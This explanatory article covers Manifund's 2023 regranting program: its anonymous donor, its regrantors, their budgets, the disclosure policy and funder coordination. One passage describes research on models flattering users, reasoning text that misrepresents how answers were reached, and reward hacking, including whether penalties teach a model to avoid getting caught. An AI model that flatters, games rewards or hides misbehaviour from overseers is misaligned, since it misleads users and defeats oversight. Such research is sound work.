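# Manifund's 2023 regranting program and its anonymous donor

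## Where the program came from and who paid for it

In July 2023 Manifund, an American charity with a staff of two, announced that it would divide about $2 million among a few chosen individuals, each of whom would decide which projects to fund. Most of the money would go to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D", supplied $1.5 million. Fourteen people held budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 at the launch, and the round was to last six months or until the money ran out. Manifund has run the program every year since, and in a fundraising appeal, *Regranting in 2026*, it counted $5.2 million in budgets to date.

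In regranting, a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. In its launch post, Manifund argued that this suits a donor who cares about a field but doesn't know which projects in it need money. Regrantors hear about projects through friends and colleagues that a foundation would miss, and one person with a budget decides faster than a committee.

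The post went up on the EA Forum (2023) on 5 July. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Most of the funders discussed here, and most of the people who have described the program, belong to the movement or came out of it. Nearly all the evidence about the program comes from Manifund and its regrantors.

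### The Future Fund's version

Manifund credits the model to the Future Fund, a foundation that drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nick Beckstead set out the plan on 28 February 2022 in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*. The fund had invited 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, and would typically give each a budget of between $250,000 and a few million dollars, which expired after about six months. A regrantor found a project, handled all communication with the recipient and sent in a recommendation. Staff then checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable status, and paid if they found no problems. They were less willing to approve grants to organizations that EA funders already supported, because the program was meant to find new things to fund. The fund did not plan to publish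 the regrantors' names.

By early April the program had more than 100 regrantors, plus another 50 or 60 people who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own. The fund usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this speed mattered. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and wrote to offer him funding to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm, which he had to answer soon. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he accepted it.

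The Future Fund paid its regrantors according to how many grants they made and how good the grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the Future Fund later funded a project that the regrantor had seeded. Manifund's regrantors in 2023 were volunteers. Austin Chen, who ran Manifund with Rachel Weinberg, wrote in a comment on the launch post that he suspected the Future Fund's pay scheme created bad incentives and looked bad. He planned to return to the question of pay later.

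In its June update, the Future Fund said that regranting was the funding method its staff were "currently most excited about" of those it had tried. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their public application round. About 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make even without deferring to the regrantor. That figure is reassuring about waste, but it also means that deference changed the outcome for only about a fifth of the money, and that regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects. More than half of the regrantors had not made any grants.

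The people running the Future Fund's regranting program wrote this assessment less than four months in. They planned a more systematic review for October 2022. In November FTX collapsed, owing its customers billions of dollars, and the Future Fund ended with it. When Manifund told readers in 2023 that the Future Fund had found regranting very promising, it had only the June update to rely on.

Manifund may also have overstated how much the Future Fund's regrantors gave out. According to Manifund's launch post, the fund "ended up distributing ~$100m" through them in six months. The June update reports that the fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had made 168 grants worth about $31 million by the middle of that month. At that pace, the total by the end of September would have been about $60 million. Regrantors may have sped up as the deadline approached, but the $100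 million is more safely read as the budget than as the amount distributed. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million. Manifund, with a fiftieth of the budget, asked for proposals between $1,000 and $200,000.

### Manifund before D

One of those large Future Fund regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a company Chen cofounded. Its website lets people bet play money on future events. Manifund was the company's charitable arm, and its legal entity, Manifold for Charity, was a registered nonprofit to which Americans could make tax-deductible gifts. Before 2023, the charitable work consisted mostly of forecasting tournaments and a project, paid for by the Future Fund, that let Manifold's users donate their winnings to charity.

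Manifund's funding website began when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted a low-stakes trial of impact certificates before using them for his next round of grants. Impact certificates are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. The trial was for small forecasting projects, a subject Alexander felt able to judge. Manifold's programmers were busy, so Chen hired Weinberg, whose programming projects he had seen, on a six-week contract that grew into a full-time job. Chen and Weinberg had a working site in two weeks. About 20 projects eventually shared a prize pool of roughly $30,000.

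Weinberg and Chen met at a conference in August 2022 and married in June 2023. In an application to the startup accelerator Y Combinator later that year, Manifund said that Weinberg did more of the coding while Chen handled marketing, fundraising and communications. Chen was not full time and still spent about 30% of his hours on Manifold. Neither had been a professional grantmaker, and Weinberg said that nobody would have hired her as one.

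### D's offer

In May 2023 someone introduced Manifund to D, the anonymous donor. D liked how the Future Fund had done regranting and wanted to fund their own set of regrantors with $1.5 million over the year, fifty times the prize pool of the forecasting round.

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave five reasons for agreeing to run the program. It could reuse the website, charity and payment system it had built for Alexander's minigrants. Regranting had already helped Manifold, whose first investment round started with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor. Chen and Weinberg thought they could treat grantees better than other funders did, with quicker answers and more involved grantmakers. They hoped that regrantors and grantees would later return as investors and founders in impact certificate rounds. They also had time to run the program while they waited for the forecasting projects to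 finish.

These read like the reasons of a small startup that has just met a large customer, which probably makes them honest. D's money determined what Manifund did in the second half of 2023, but Manifund saw its purpose as impact certificates rather than regranting. Its Y Combinator application describes the organization as "Equity for charitable projects", meaning impact certificates, and lists the regranting program as one of three rounds it had run. At the end of the year, when most of its $2 million in grants had gone out through regrantors, Manifund still called certificates its most exciting project.

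There was also a case for the program on its merits, which FTX's collapse had strengthened. A major source of money had vanished, the remaining funders were slow to answer, and Chen and Weinberg had experienced this as applicants. Within hours of the launch, Chen wrote in an application to Lightspeed Grants, another new program that promised fast decisions, that EA funding was "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial".

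The program was already running before the public heard of it. In the comments under the July post, Chen wrote that the regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier and were spending more slowly than he had expected. So D's money was available to regrantors within perhaps a month of the first introduction, which is very quick for a gift of this size.

### Where the $2 million came from

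By the summer, Manifold for Charity had received about $2.4 million. Chen listed the sources on Manifold, where he was offering a reward for ideas about whom to ask next. Manifund gave the same breakdown in its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a request for $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then the largest funder in the field.

| Source | Amount | Given for | Use in the 2023 round |
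|---|---|---|---|
| D | $1.5 million | Regranting | Budgets of the five large regrantors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | about $0.4 million | Anything Manifund chose | Most of the small regrantors' budgets |
| Future Fund | $0.5 million | Charity prediction markets | None planned |

(The list on Manifold has one more line, about $10,000 from a wedding.)

SFF is a funder associated with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its grant was for general support, so spending it on regranting was Manifund's decision. After planning the program with D, Chen and Weinberg concluded that five regrantors were too few. They thought members of a larger group would talk to each other more and find a wider range of projects, so they funded additional regrantors from Manifund's own budget. The 2023 round was therefore two programs with separate funding, one that D paid for and a smaller one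 that Manifund added.

The Future Fund's half million was more awkward. It was meant for the scheme that turned prediction market winnings into donations, and by July 2023 Manifund had spent only about $120,000 of it. Readers of the launch post asked whether FTX money was funding the new grants. Chen answered that he intended to pay for regrants from D's gift and the SFF grant, and that the Future Fund money was "in a bit of limbo". It was still funding the donation scheme, and he had not ruled out using the rest for something else. He called the ethical questions thorny and hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, without restricting Manifund's options. He did not spell the questions out, but the obvious one is whether a charity should spend money that may have belonged to FTX's customers. A bankrupt company's estate can also sometimes sue to recover past gifts, though Chen did not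 give that as his reason.

Chen also volunteered that the Future Fund's $1 million investment had gone to Manifold the company, and that Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, had received shares in return. On Chen's account, then, no FTX money was meant for the 2023 regrants, but the organization distributing them had benefited a good deal from FTX.

The different funding sources also explain why accounts of the round give different totals. D alone gave $1.5 million. Adding SFF's $0.4 million makes $1.9 million, the figure in the Y Combinator application. The launch post rounds this up to "~$2 million". The application describes working "with an anonymous donor to distribute ~$1.9m", which a reader could easily take to mean that D gave all of it. The review of 2023 lists $1.4 million for the large regrantors and $400,000 for the small ones, or $1.8 million together. It also gives a total of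 $2.06 million sent to projects, but that covers everything on the site that year, including impact certificates and gifts from the general public. Manifund's figures are round numbers that do not quite agree, but the differences are too small to matter much.

Chen wanted to move about $10 million by the end of 2023, and on the day of the launch he asked Lightspeed for $500,000 towards that goal. Deposits on the site totaled $2.22 million, according to Manifund's review. D remained the program's largest backer by a wide margin.

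### What is known about D

D seems to have had little involvement in the round after the money and the regrantors were settled. D nominated the large regrantors. One of them, Aschenbrenner, had co-written the Future Fund's posts on regranting, so the new program shared a person with the old one as well as a design. Manifund told D in advance that Chen and Weinberg would each hold a small budget. When a commenter suggested chat channels where donors could talk to their regrantors, Chen guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest. D did review the grants at the midpoint, in September, and was open to a second year.

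The best evidence of what D wanted to fund is secondhand. According to the launch post, regrantors could give to any cause. But one of them, defending the cohort against a complaint that it was too uniform, wrote in the comments that work on AI safety was "sort of what the donor wanted".

D's anonymity came up again a year later, in the discussion under Chen's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024), a new funding round that also had an unnamed donor. Patrick Gruban, who was considering whether an EA organization like his should take part, read Manifund's public documents and called its large anonymous gifts a "yellow flag" when combined with weak governance. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that he and Manifund both knew who the 2023 donor was, that he saw no red flags, and that the donor simply did not want to be named in public. Another commenter noted that the tax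 authorities would also get the name, on a non-public tax schedule.

The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. Nanda did not accept that the secrecy counted against Manifund's judgment, but he agreed that it should make anyone deciding whether to take Manifund's money hesitate, because recipients who cannot look into the donor have to trust that Manifund has done so properly. That seems right, and for the 2023 round the public has Manifund's word and Nanda's to go on. Nanda also added the correction that the 2023 and 2024 donors may be different people. Chen described the 2024 donor as a committed, long-standing EA whom he deeply respected, but neither he nor Manifund has described D that way.

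## How regrantors were chosen and how much each could give

D nominated the five large regrantors, each of whom could give up to about $400,000. Manifund chose the small regrantors, who had about $50,000 each. In the launch post, Manifund wrote only that "we chose" people who shared its values and prioritized global catastrophic risks, so readers had to ask who had picked each group. Manifund explained this in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong.

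### D's five

D picked people who were already well known in AI safety. In its review of 2023, Manifund mentions four of them: Evan Hubinger, Adam Gleave, Leopold Aschenbrenner and a "Dan" who must be Dan Hendrycks. Tristan Hume is almost certainly the fifth, because he gave $150,000 to a single project, three times a small regrantor's budget. Hubinger and Hume both worked at the AI company Anthropic. Gleave and Hendrycks ran research nonprofits, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety. Aschenbrenner, who has since become an investor, was apparently at OpenAI. Manifund included OpenAI in a list of regrantors' employers that it gave Open Philanthropy in September 2023, and he is the only regrantor who seems to fit.

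Like Aschenbrenner, Gleave had worked on a grant program before. He had spent two years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an EA fund whose managers score and vote on applications.

### Manifund's eleven

Manifund gave smaller budgets of its own to people with less of a track record. It called this "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, in which a donor backs many projects that are unlikely to succeed and hopes that a few do well enough to make up for the rest. Chen wrote in a comment on the launch post that regrantors did not need grantmaking experience, and that Manifund might even prefer people without it, since a senior grantmaker can usually find money for a good project elsewhere.

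Chen also hoped to train grantmakers. In his launch-day application to Lightspeed Grants, he asked for money to fund "5-20 offbeat individuals", some of whom might have no ties to EA. He thought that if three or four regrantors went on to full-time jobs at established funders, that alone might justify the program.

The first small regrantors included Chen and Weinberg, as well as Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency fund so he could give away his earnings, and Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on biosecurity at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. One regrantor guessed that Manifund had picked him for his forecasting record on Manifold.

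After the launch, anyone could apply. Fifteen people applied in the first week, as Austin Chen reported in *What we're funding (week 1)* (2023), and Manifund took on two of them, Renan Araujo and Joel Becker. Araujo helped start new projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and Manifund expected his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America to lead him to projects that other grantmakers would miss. Becker was the most profitable forecaster on Manifold. He already knew Chen, who had taken part in a fellowship Becker once ran, as Becker mentions in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*.

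Ryan Kidd had joined by about the start of August. He was co-director of SERI MATS (now MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, and Manifund valued his knowledge of new people in the field. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, was the fourth and last applicant to get a budget that year.

Manifund had more candidates than it could fund. After the first week, its waitlist included experts in catastrophe preparedness, European AI policy and campaigning for a moratorium on AI. In September it was getting about one strong new application a week. Chen had asked Lightspeed for $500,000, about 60% of it for new regrantors, which was enough for six more at $50,000 each. Lightspeed and Open Philanthropy both turned him down.

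### Twelve, fourteen or sixteen

Manifund's counts of its regrantors differ. The announcement on Manifund's website gives "~12", the version on the EA Forum gives 14, and the year-end review gives five large and eleven small regrantors, 16 in total. The 12 is rounded and possibly from an earlier draft. The other two counts are harder to reconcile, because the four successful applicants should have raised the total from 14 to 18.

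One of the original 14 regrantors, who went by the name Qualy the Lightbulb, withdrew within about a month for personal reasons. A second, whom Manifund has not named, probably dropped out too. Qualy's departure left 17 regrantors, including the four applicants, but an older copy of Manifund's list of people begins with only 16, who match the review's five and eleven. Apart from the four applicants, those 16 include 12 of the original 14, so one person besides Qualy is missing.

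| Regrantor | Work in 2023 | Chosen by | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | D | about $400,000, with a $50,000 increase |
| Tristan Hume | Anthropic | D | about $400,000 |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | D | about $400,000 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | D | about $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | D | about $400,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Cryptocurrency fund | Manifund | about $50,000, with a $50,000 increase |
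| Isaak Freeman | Mathematics student, Berkeley | Manifund | about $50,000 |
| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities | Manifund | about $50,000 |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | 1Day Sooner | Manifund | about $50,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Blogger | Manifund | about $50,000 |
| Austin Chen | Manifund and Manifold | Manifund | $50,000 |
| Rachel Weinberg | Manifund | Manifund | $50,000 |
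| Renan Araujo | Rethink Priorities | Manifund, on application | about $50,000 |
| Joel Becker | Forecaster, former head of a fellowship | Manifund, on application | $50,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | SERI MATS | Manifund, on application | $50,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | Researcher and forecaster | Manifund, on application | about $50,000 |

The site has a public ledger for each regrantor, and Becker's and Kidd's both open with a $50,000 deposit. Becker's 2023 grants total $51,000, which is his whole budget plus a $1,000 donation to it. Manifund had hoped for many such donations to regrantors, but very few people made them.

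### Promising more than the pool held

Manifund told 16 regrantors that they could give away a combined total of about $2.55 million, but it had $1.8 million to give. The five large regrantors could each give up to $400,000, or $2.0 million in total, from a pool of $1.4 million. The other eleven had budgets of $50,000 each, or $550,000 in total, from a pool of $400,000.

Manifund did this because it expected some regrantors to give little or drop out. It states this reason for the small regrantors, and the reason presumably applied to the large ones too. The expectation was reasonable, since many of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants and Chen's own were off to a slow start. If Manifund had set aside the full amount for everyone, money would have sat unused in the accounts of people too busy to use it. The available money would cover every grant as long as regrantors spent no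 more than about 70% of their ceilings on average.

For most of the year the large regrantors spent much less than that. Aschenbrenner was an exception, giving $400,000 to one project in two installments. This left about $1.0 million for the other four, whose ceilings totaled at least $1.6 million. Two weeks before the end of the year, much of that money was still unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave all submitted last-minute recommendations, which together exceeded what Manifund had left, so it refused two grants that it would have approved at any other time. In the review it apologized to the two applicants for possibly raising false hopes and giving them "a pretty bad experience".

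Manifund's regrantors all faced the same deadline, which pushed the large regrantors to spend at the same time, the only case the plan could not cover. Until December, a regrantor who held on to money kept the chance of finding a better project. Once the budget was about to expire, funding any decent project was better than leaving the money unspent. An airline can sell more tickets than seats because its passengers miss their flights for unrelated reasons, but the large regrantors had a shared reason to spend at once.

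The rush may also have lowered the quality of the grants. Manifund thought it unlikely that the best opportunities had all come along in the last weeks of December, and more likely that the regrantors could have found slightly better projects earlier or funded the same projects sooner. That seems right on average, though not every late grant was poor. Hendrycks gave $190,000, probably as part of the rush, for a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge. Manifund dates that grant to January 2024 and now ranks it among its best regrants.

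Manifund concluded that it should not again reward regrantors for waiting until the last week. Under its plans for 2026, with $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each. These starting budgets total $4 million, and most of the rest could go to regrantors who use their first budgets well.

### Raising the budgets of good regrantors

In 2023, about a month after the launch, Manifund gave Hubinger and Abramovitch another $50,000 each for the "excellent regrants" they had initiated. Both had also approached promising people and reviewed proposals from the open call, Manifund's standing invitation to post a project on its site. The increase doubled Abramovitch's budget and raised Hubinger's by about an eighth.

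In its application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund argued that such increases motivate regrantors, move authority to people who have done well and quantify their track record. But after a month no project had results to judge, so the increases rewarded effort and grants that looked good to Manifund. Those are fair reasons to give someone more money, but weak evidence of a good track record.

Both sizes of budget also seem to have been too small. Manifund came to think $400,000 was too little to make very busy people spend much time looking for projects. Becker thought that with $50,000, nobody would tell him about a great person who should start a great organization, because that would cost more than he had. In the comments under his essay, he estimated that he had passed up more than $200,000 of grants he would have liked to make. Abramovitch thought he could give away more than $500,000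 a year. In a reply, Manifund put the figure for most small regrantors at $200,000 to $500,000.

Becker doubted that last claim, and his own experience is a good argument against it. He had wanted to make his best grant, $7,200 to a researcher on AI consciousness, from the first day. After roughly the first $10,000, he wrote, Manifund was betting on his taste rather than his private knowledge, which he found less exciting. If other regrantors were like him, many regrantors with small budgets would find more good grants than a few with large ones. But regrantors with small budgets can't launch an organization unless several of them agree on it.

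### The founders' own budgets

Chen and Weinberg, who are married, each had a $50,000 budget. An anonymous commenter on the launch post objected to this as a conflict of interest, because someone close to the head of the organization had received charitable money to give away despite having no record as a grantmaker. Another commenter was less concerned about the relationship but thought it was a mistake for the two to choose themselves as regrantors.

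Chen replied that the budgets were mainly for testing the site, since he and Weinberg could not build a good tool for regrantors without making grants themselves. He added that staff make the grants at every EA funder, and that D had known in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and had not wanted a budget at first. But she wrote nearly all the site's code, and within weeks her grants had led her to change the site's questions for regrantors, its method of setting funding targets and many smaller things. She argued that without her budget the money would have been sitting in a bank.

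The testing argument is good, but it doesn't explain the amount. Other commenters suggested $5,000 or $10,000. Chen replied that $10,000 is a single grant, enough for a month or two of someone's salary. But one of Weinberg's first two grants was for $2,500, and Chen soon made one for $2,500 and two for $500. A few grants of that size would have let them test every page of the site. Weinberg's point about the bank also weakened within a week, when Manifund had candidates it could not afford. The founders' budgets made up a quarter of the $400,000 pool and would have funded two people from the waitlist.

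The thread also left some confusion about who had approved what. Chen wrote that he had consulted Scott Alexander and a board of advisors before hiring Weinberg, and the anonymous commenter took this as approval of her budget. Another reader said D was the one entitled to object. But the small budgets came from Manifund's own funds, so in practice Manifund alone decided. Its legal board consisted of Chen and two people who had joined when the charity did little except pass on Manifold users' donations. In its review, Manifund listed the board among the things it wanted to improve.

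At the end of the year, Manifund disclosed a different overlap, which nobody in the thread had mentioned. It had lent $300,000 to AltX, Abramovitch's trading firm, and earned what it called a nice return. The loan gave Manifund a financial interest in the business of a regrantor whose grants it was also judging.

### Unpaid work

A commenter who had worked with the LTFF wrote that grantmaking is hard work and that regrantors should be paid as the amounts grow. Chen had considered paying them but could not decide whether to do so by the grant, by the hour or as a percentage. The commenter then proposed a market in which regrantors could ask for a fee of perhaps 5% and donors could consider the fee when choosing among them. Chen liked the idea, but the 2023 regrantors remained volunteers.

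Becker estimated that his eight grants required about 59 hours of work, with a range of 42 to 85, and said he spent more than that because he enjoyed it. A 5% fee on his budget would have been $2,500, or about $42 per required hour. That wouldn't have changed the mind of a researcher at Anthropic, though the $20,000 a large regrantor would have earned by spending a full budget might have. Without pay, the program depended on people who liked the work or whose jobs already brought them into contact with good projects. When choosing regrantors for 2025, Manifund looked for people with at least five hours a month to spare.

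### A narrow cohort

A commenter named Gideon pointed out that regrantors who all know the same people will not find much that a central funder misses. He saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia, and he wanted more women and more people from the humanities and social sciences. He also suggested giving a budget to a skeptic of longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Another commenter, on LessWrong, asked for a regrantor from one of several groups with a different approach to AI risk, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation, and admitted that this would help their own project.

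One regrantor replied that he did live in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought the important differences were in which opportunities regrantors knew about and how they thought about the long-term future, and that Manifund had done a decent job on these. Another reader said that anyone starting a project recruits from the people they know, and that a blind application process has drawbacks too.

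Manifund mostly agreed with the critics. It called the first cohort "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and was disappointed to have so few people even from Britain, EA's other main center. It said this was because it was based in San Francisco and knew people there. It invited suggestions, and Chen said he would love to find regrantors who were Republicans or had not been to college.

Gideon was right to worry that regrantors' contacts would overlap. Hume gave $150,000 to MATS, which fellow regrantor Kidd helped run, and Becker gave $8,000 to a project of Sempere's, another regrantor. Both may have been good grants, but Manifund did not need a network of regrantors to find projects run by its own regrantors. The applications helped somewhat, mainly through Araujo, and the waitlist would have helped more. D's money could not fix the problem because it had gone to five people working on AI safety.

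By 2025, Manifund was choosing regrantors partly for the places, subjects and kinds of organization they covered, but it has made little progress. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists more than 30 people, with only one under the heading for those with "interesting networks" who could bring in other countries, fields and age groups. That person is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, where one of the earlier regrantors also works.

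## How a grant was made and published, and how other funders worked

Most grants were supposed to begin with a conversation between a regrantor and someone who needed money. Manifund expected everything after that to take less than two weeks. The regrantor decided how much to give and published a write-up. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. If the grant passed, they sent the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdrew it.

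People who didn't know a regrantor could post a proposal through the open call, where regrantors and the public could fund it, much as on Kickstarter. The two-week promise did not cover these proposals, and many sat on the site indefinitely because nobody took an interest. Manifund received 150 proposals this way in 2023 and made 54 grants in total, including grants to projects that regrantors had found themselves.

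Manifund's staff checked grants only lightly. Manifund reserved the right to veto a grant for any reason but said it would "strongly defer" to its regrantors. The only refusals it reported in its review of the year were the two in December, when the money had run out. The main safeguard against a regrantor's poor judgment was that other people could read the write-up and object.

### Regrantors' own projects, politics and companies

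The 2023 rules let regrantors fund their own projects, though Manifund said it would examine those grants more closely. Manifund now allows such grants only in certain circumstances and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

Becker was stricter with himself. He had a conflict of interest with the recipient of a biosecurity project, so he recommended the project to Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700. But Gleave gave $10,500 to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a researcher he had mentored and still worked with. Manifund presented this as a strength of regranting, because Gleave had a lot of context for judging the project. That is true, but a close working relationship is also a good reason to get a second opinion, which the process did not require.

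US law set firmer limits. A 501(c)(3) charity like Manifund cannot support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Manifund therefore ruled out donations to political campaigns, but advocacy was harder to classify. When Holly Elmore asked for money to organize people in favor of a moratorium on advanced AI, Manifund had to work out how much of this work it could fund. In the meantime, she raised money from individuals on GoFundMe. Chen later supported her from his own regranting budget.

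For-profit companies could receive money after extra checks. Lantern Bioworks, a startup that wanted to prevent cavities with genetically modified bacteria, got $40,000 from Chen's and Freeman's budgets. Manifund invested the money through a contract that typically converts into shares when a startup next raises money.

### Aschenbrenner's grant to Ethan Perez

Around August 2023 Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, told Aschenbrenner that his projects were badly short of computing power. Perez was supervising four projects outside the company. They had 11 full-time collaborators, eight from SERI MATS and three from universities. Gleave's FAR AI would administer the money. The proposal and the later discussion are on one public page, Manifund's *4 different projects*. Perez wanted to pay for four lines of work:

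- Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Perez's collaborators had found models that flattered users and repeated their opinions back to them, even false ones. They wanted to know how far the human ratings were to blame.
- In "debate", a model gives the best arguments for and against an answer so that a person can judge it more easily. In early tests, debates written by GPT-4 had helped Claude with tasks on which Claude was the weaker model.
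- Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but the text doesn't always reflect how they reached the answer. One test is to insert mistakes at different points and see whether the answer changes. This means generating the reasoning many times, which is expensive.
- Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the trainer did not want. The team was testing whether penalizing a model for this teaches it to stop or to avoid getting caught.

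Aschenbrenner's write-up was two short paragraphs and a note. He respected Perez as a researcher, thought him very good at getting things done and considered the research worthwhile. The collaborators from SERI MATS were probably junior, so their training might be much of the benefit. But Perez was enthusiastic about the projects, and Aschenbrenner put a lot of weight on that. Perez had contacted him only a couple of days earlier, and Aschenbrenner thought it important to solve the problem quickly. He gave $200,000, which he expected to last about two months. Before committing more, he wanted to see whether OpenAI would provide some of the computing credits.

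On 24 October he gave his remaining $200,000 and posted an update from Perez. Two projects had led to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, one on whether human feedback causes flattery and the other on training models that handle both images and text. Perez expected a paper on written reasoning in about two months, and public results on debate and reward hacking within about four. Perez had enough money left for six weeks.

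Readers could check much of this, because the page gives the amounts, the people and the earlier research behind each project, and the October update set dates by which papers should appear. A careful reader could also notice that the work on images and text was not in the original proposal. The sum was harder to assess, because the proposal had no budget and Aschenbrenner did not explain how he chose $200,000. Some of the money was likely to buy credits from OpenAI, which was apparently Aschenbrenner's employer, and he did not mention this as a possible conflict. It probably made no difference, because the amount was trivial for OpenAI and he had first tried to get credits from the company.

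Manifund later asked regrantors to state their reservations, how they had chosen the amount and any conflicts of interest. When Aschenbrenner answered these questions for a grant to Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, he wrote that he had reviewed a budget but that it was confidential.

Paying for two months and then looking at the results was a sensible way to handle an urgent request. Still, both payments depended heavily on Aschenbrenner's trust in Perez, which received little scrutiny on the public page. The only other person who commented there suggested keeping the project open for more donations.

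### Publishing everything

For every grant, Manifund published the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the write-up. It told people with sensitive projects to apply to LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. It believed openness would let the public give feedback, hold regrantors accountable and help new grantmakers build a track record. In its application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund added that openness would also show applicants what funders were looking for.

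By the end of the year, Manifund had good evidence of a different benefit, publicity. Lantern's proposal reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology site, and drew 171 comments. Someone contacted Kidd about funding SERI MATS after seeing its page. About 40 individuals gave a total of $95,000 to projects from the open call. One applicant, Brian Wang, called his public discussion with Becker "a breath of fresh air". But Manifund gave no example of public criticism changing a regrantor's mind, which accountability would have required.

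The commenter who wanted regrantors to be paid objected that some information should be visible only to donors, and gave a grant for medical expenses as an example. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private except dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb, though he admitted that this was an unusual view. He wasn't very worried, because Manifund was a small funder and applicants had other options. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year, but it kept the policy.

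Another commenter pointed out that the policy was harder on people with rare names, because a grant for something embarrassing would appear in their search results for years, while someone named John Smith would remain hard to find. The commenter suggested making it harder to find the pages by searching for a grantee's name. That seems like it would have had little downside, since the people discussing grants on Manifund would still have seen everything.

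LTFF's experience suggests that many applicants care about privacy. Its parent organization, EA Funds, made public reports optional in 2021 after several people said that the reports had stopped them from applying. Some worried about future jobs, or didn't want it known that they had asked for help with their mental health. LTFF's report on 16 months of grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records 327 grants and 52 grantees who had asked to be left out, or about one in six. Their grants averaged $27,000, against about $40,000 for the fund as a whole. Some of the 52 might have accepted publicity if they had no choice, but the others could not have used Manifund.

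Donors told EA Funds that private grants made them less willing to give because they could not see where the money went, and some raised the issue again after FTX collapsed. EA Funds said that it passed private grants on to private funders. One donor proposed publishing the type of grant without the name, which would have addressed most of both sides' concerns.

Manifund's first newsletter led to a dispute about whether readers could trust what it published. Chen wrote that Elmore had a "stellar track record" and treated her GoFundMe page as a sign of entrepreneurial spirit. A commenter named Zach, who liked Elmore, called this "hagiography". He thought her published research was typical for her employer and that anyone could start a GoFundMe. He was especially uncomfortable with one-sided praise in a request for money.

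Chen called this a "really weird nitpick". He wrote that his praise was a subjective judgment and he would not change it, but he would welcome reasons not to fund her. Elmore was more sympathetic to Zach. She agreed that her research had not been unusually valuable and thought it was important to question inflated praise when money was involved. Another reader said he was less likely to fund a project from a promotional description because he had no time to work out how much of it was hype. Zach and this reader had the better argument, because Manifund wanted donors to rely on regrantors' judgment, and donors can only do that if regrantors save their strongest praise for the best projects.

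LTFF's reports were often franker. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wrote that he disagreed strongly with Alexander Turner's research direction but still thought funding Turner was among the fund's best decisions. Linchuan Zhang, who had recommended $200,000 for Chen's company, added a note in June 2023 saying he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value.

### Funding chicken

A week after the launch, regrantors had committed only about $70,000 across six grants. Chen guessed that they were busy, that write-ups took a while, and that some were playing "funder chicken", in which regrantors wait for one another.

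A regrantor can have good reason to wait for others to act. Suppose two regrantors with $50,000 budgets both like a $20,000 project. If one funds it, the other sees the project go ahead and still has $50,000 for something else. So both hold off while the applicant waits. Each may also want to see what the other does, since a colleague who passes on the project might know something they don't.

The problem also occurs outside regranting. *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020), a Nonprofit AF blog post for charity workers, complains that nonprofits lose time waiting for one foundation to commit so that they can use its support to win over others. Lightspeed Grants named "donor-chicken" as one of the problems it wanted to solve.

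Manifund's first remedy was a "grantathon", a three-hour video call on a Wednesday evening where regrantors could work on write-ups and reviews together. That might help with slow write-ups, but it gives nobody a reason to pay first. Becker had the better idea of making occasional small grants to show interest in a project without fully endorsing it. Weinberg offered to add 10% to other people's contributions to one proposal, and Hubinger accepted. Regrantors agreed to share the cost of the largest projects, such as the evaluation group Apollo Research. Manifund was also interested in contracts that pay early backers a bonus if a project misses its funding target, but these remained an idea in 2023.

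Regrantors continued to join grants more often than they started them. The large regrantors initiated 5 grants and supported 15, and the small ones initiated 11 and supported 41. This pattern is consistent with funding chicken, but regrantors may also have been too busy to start more grants.

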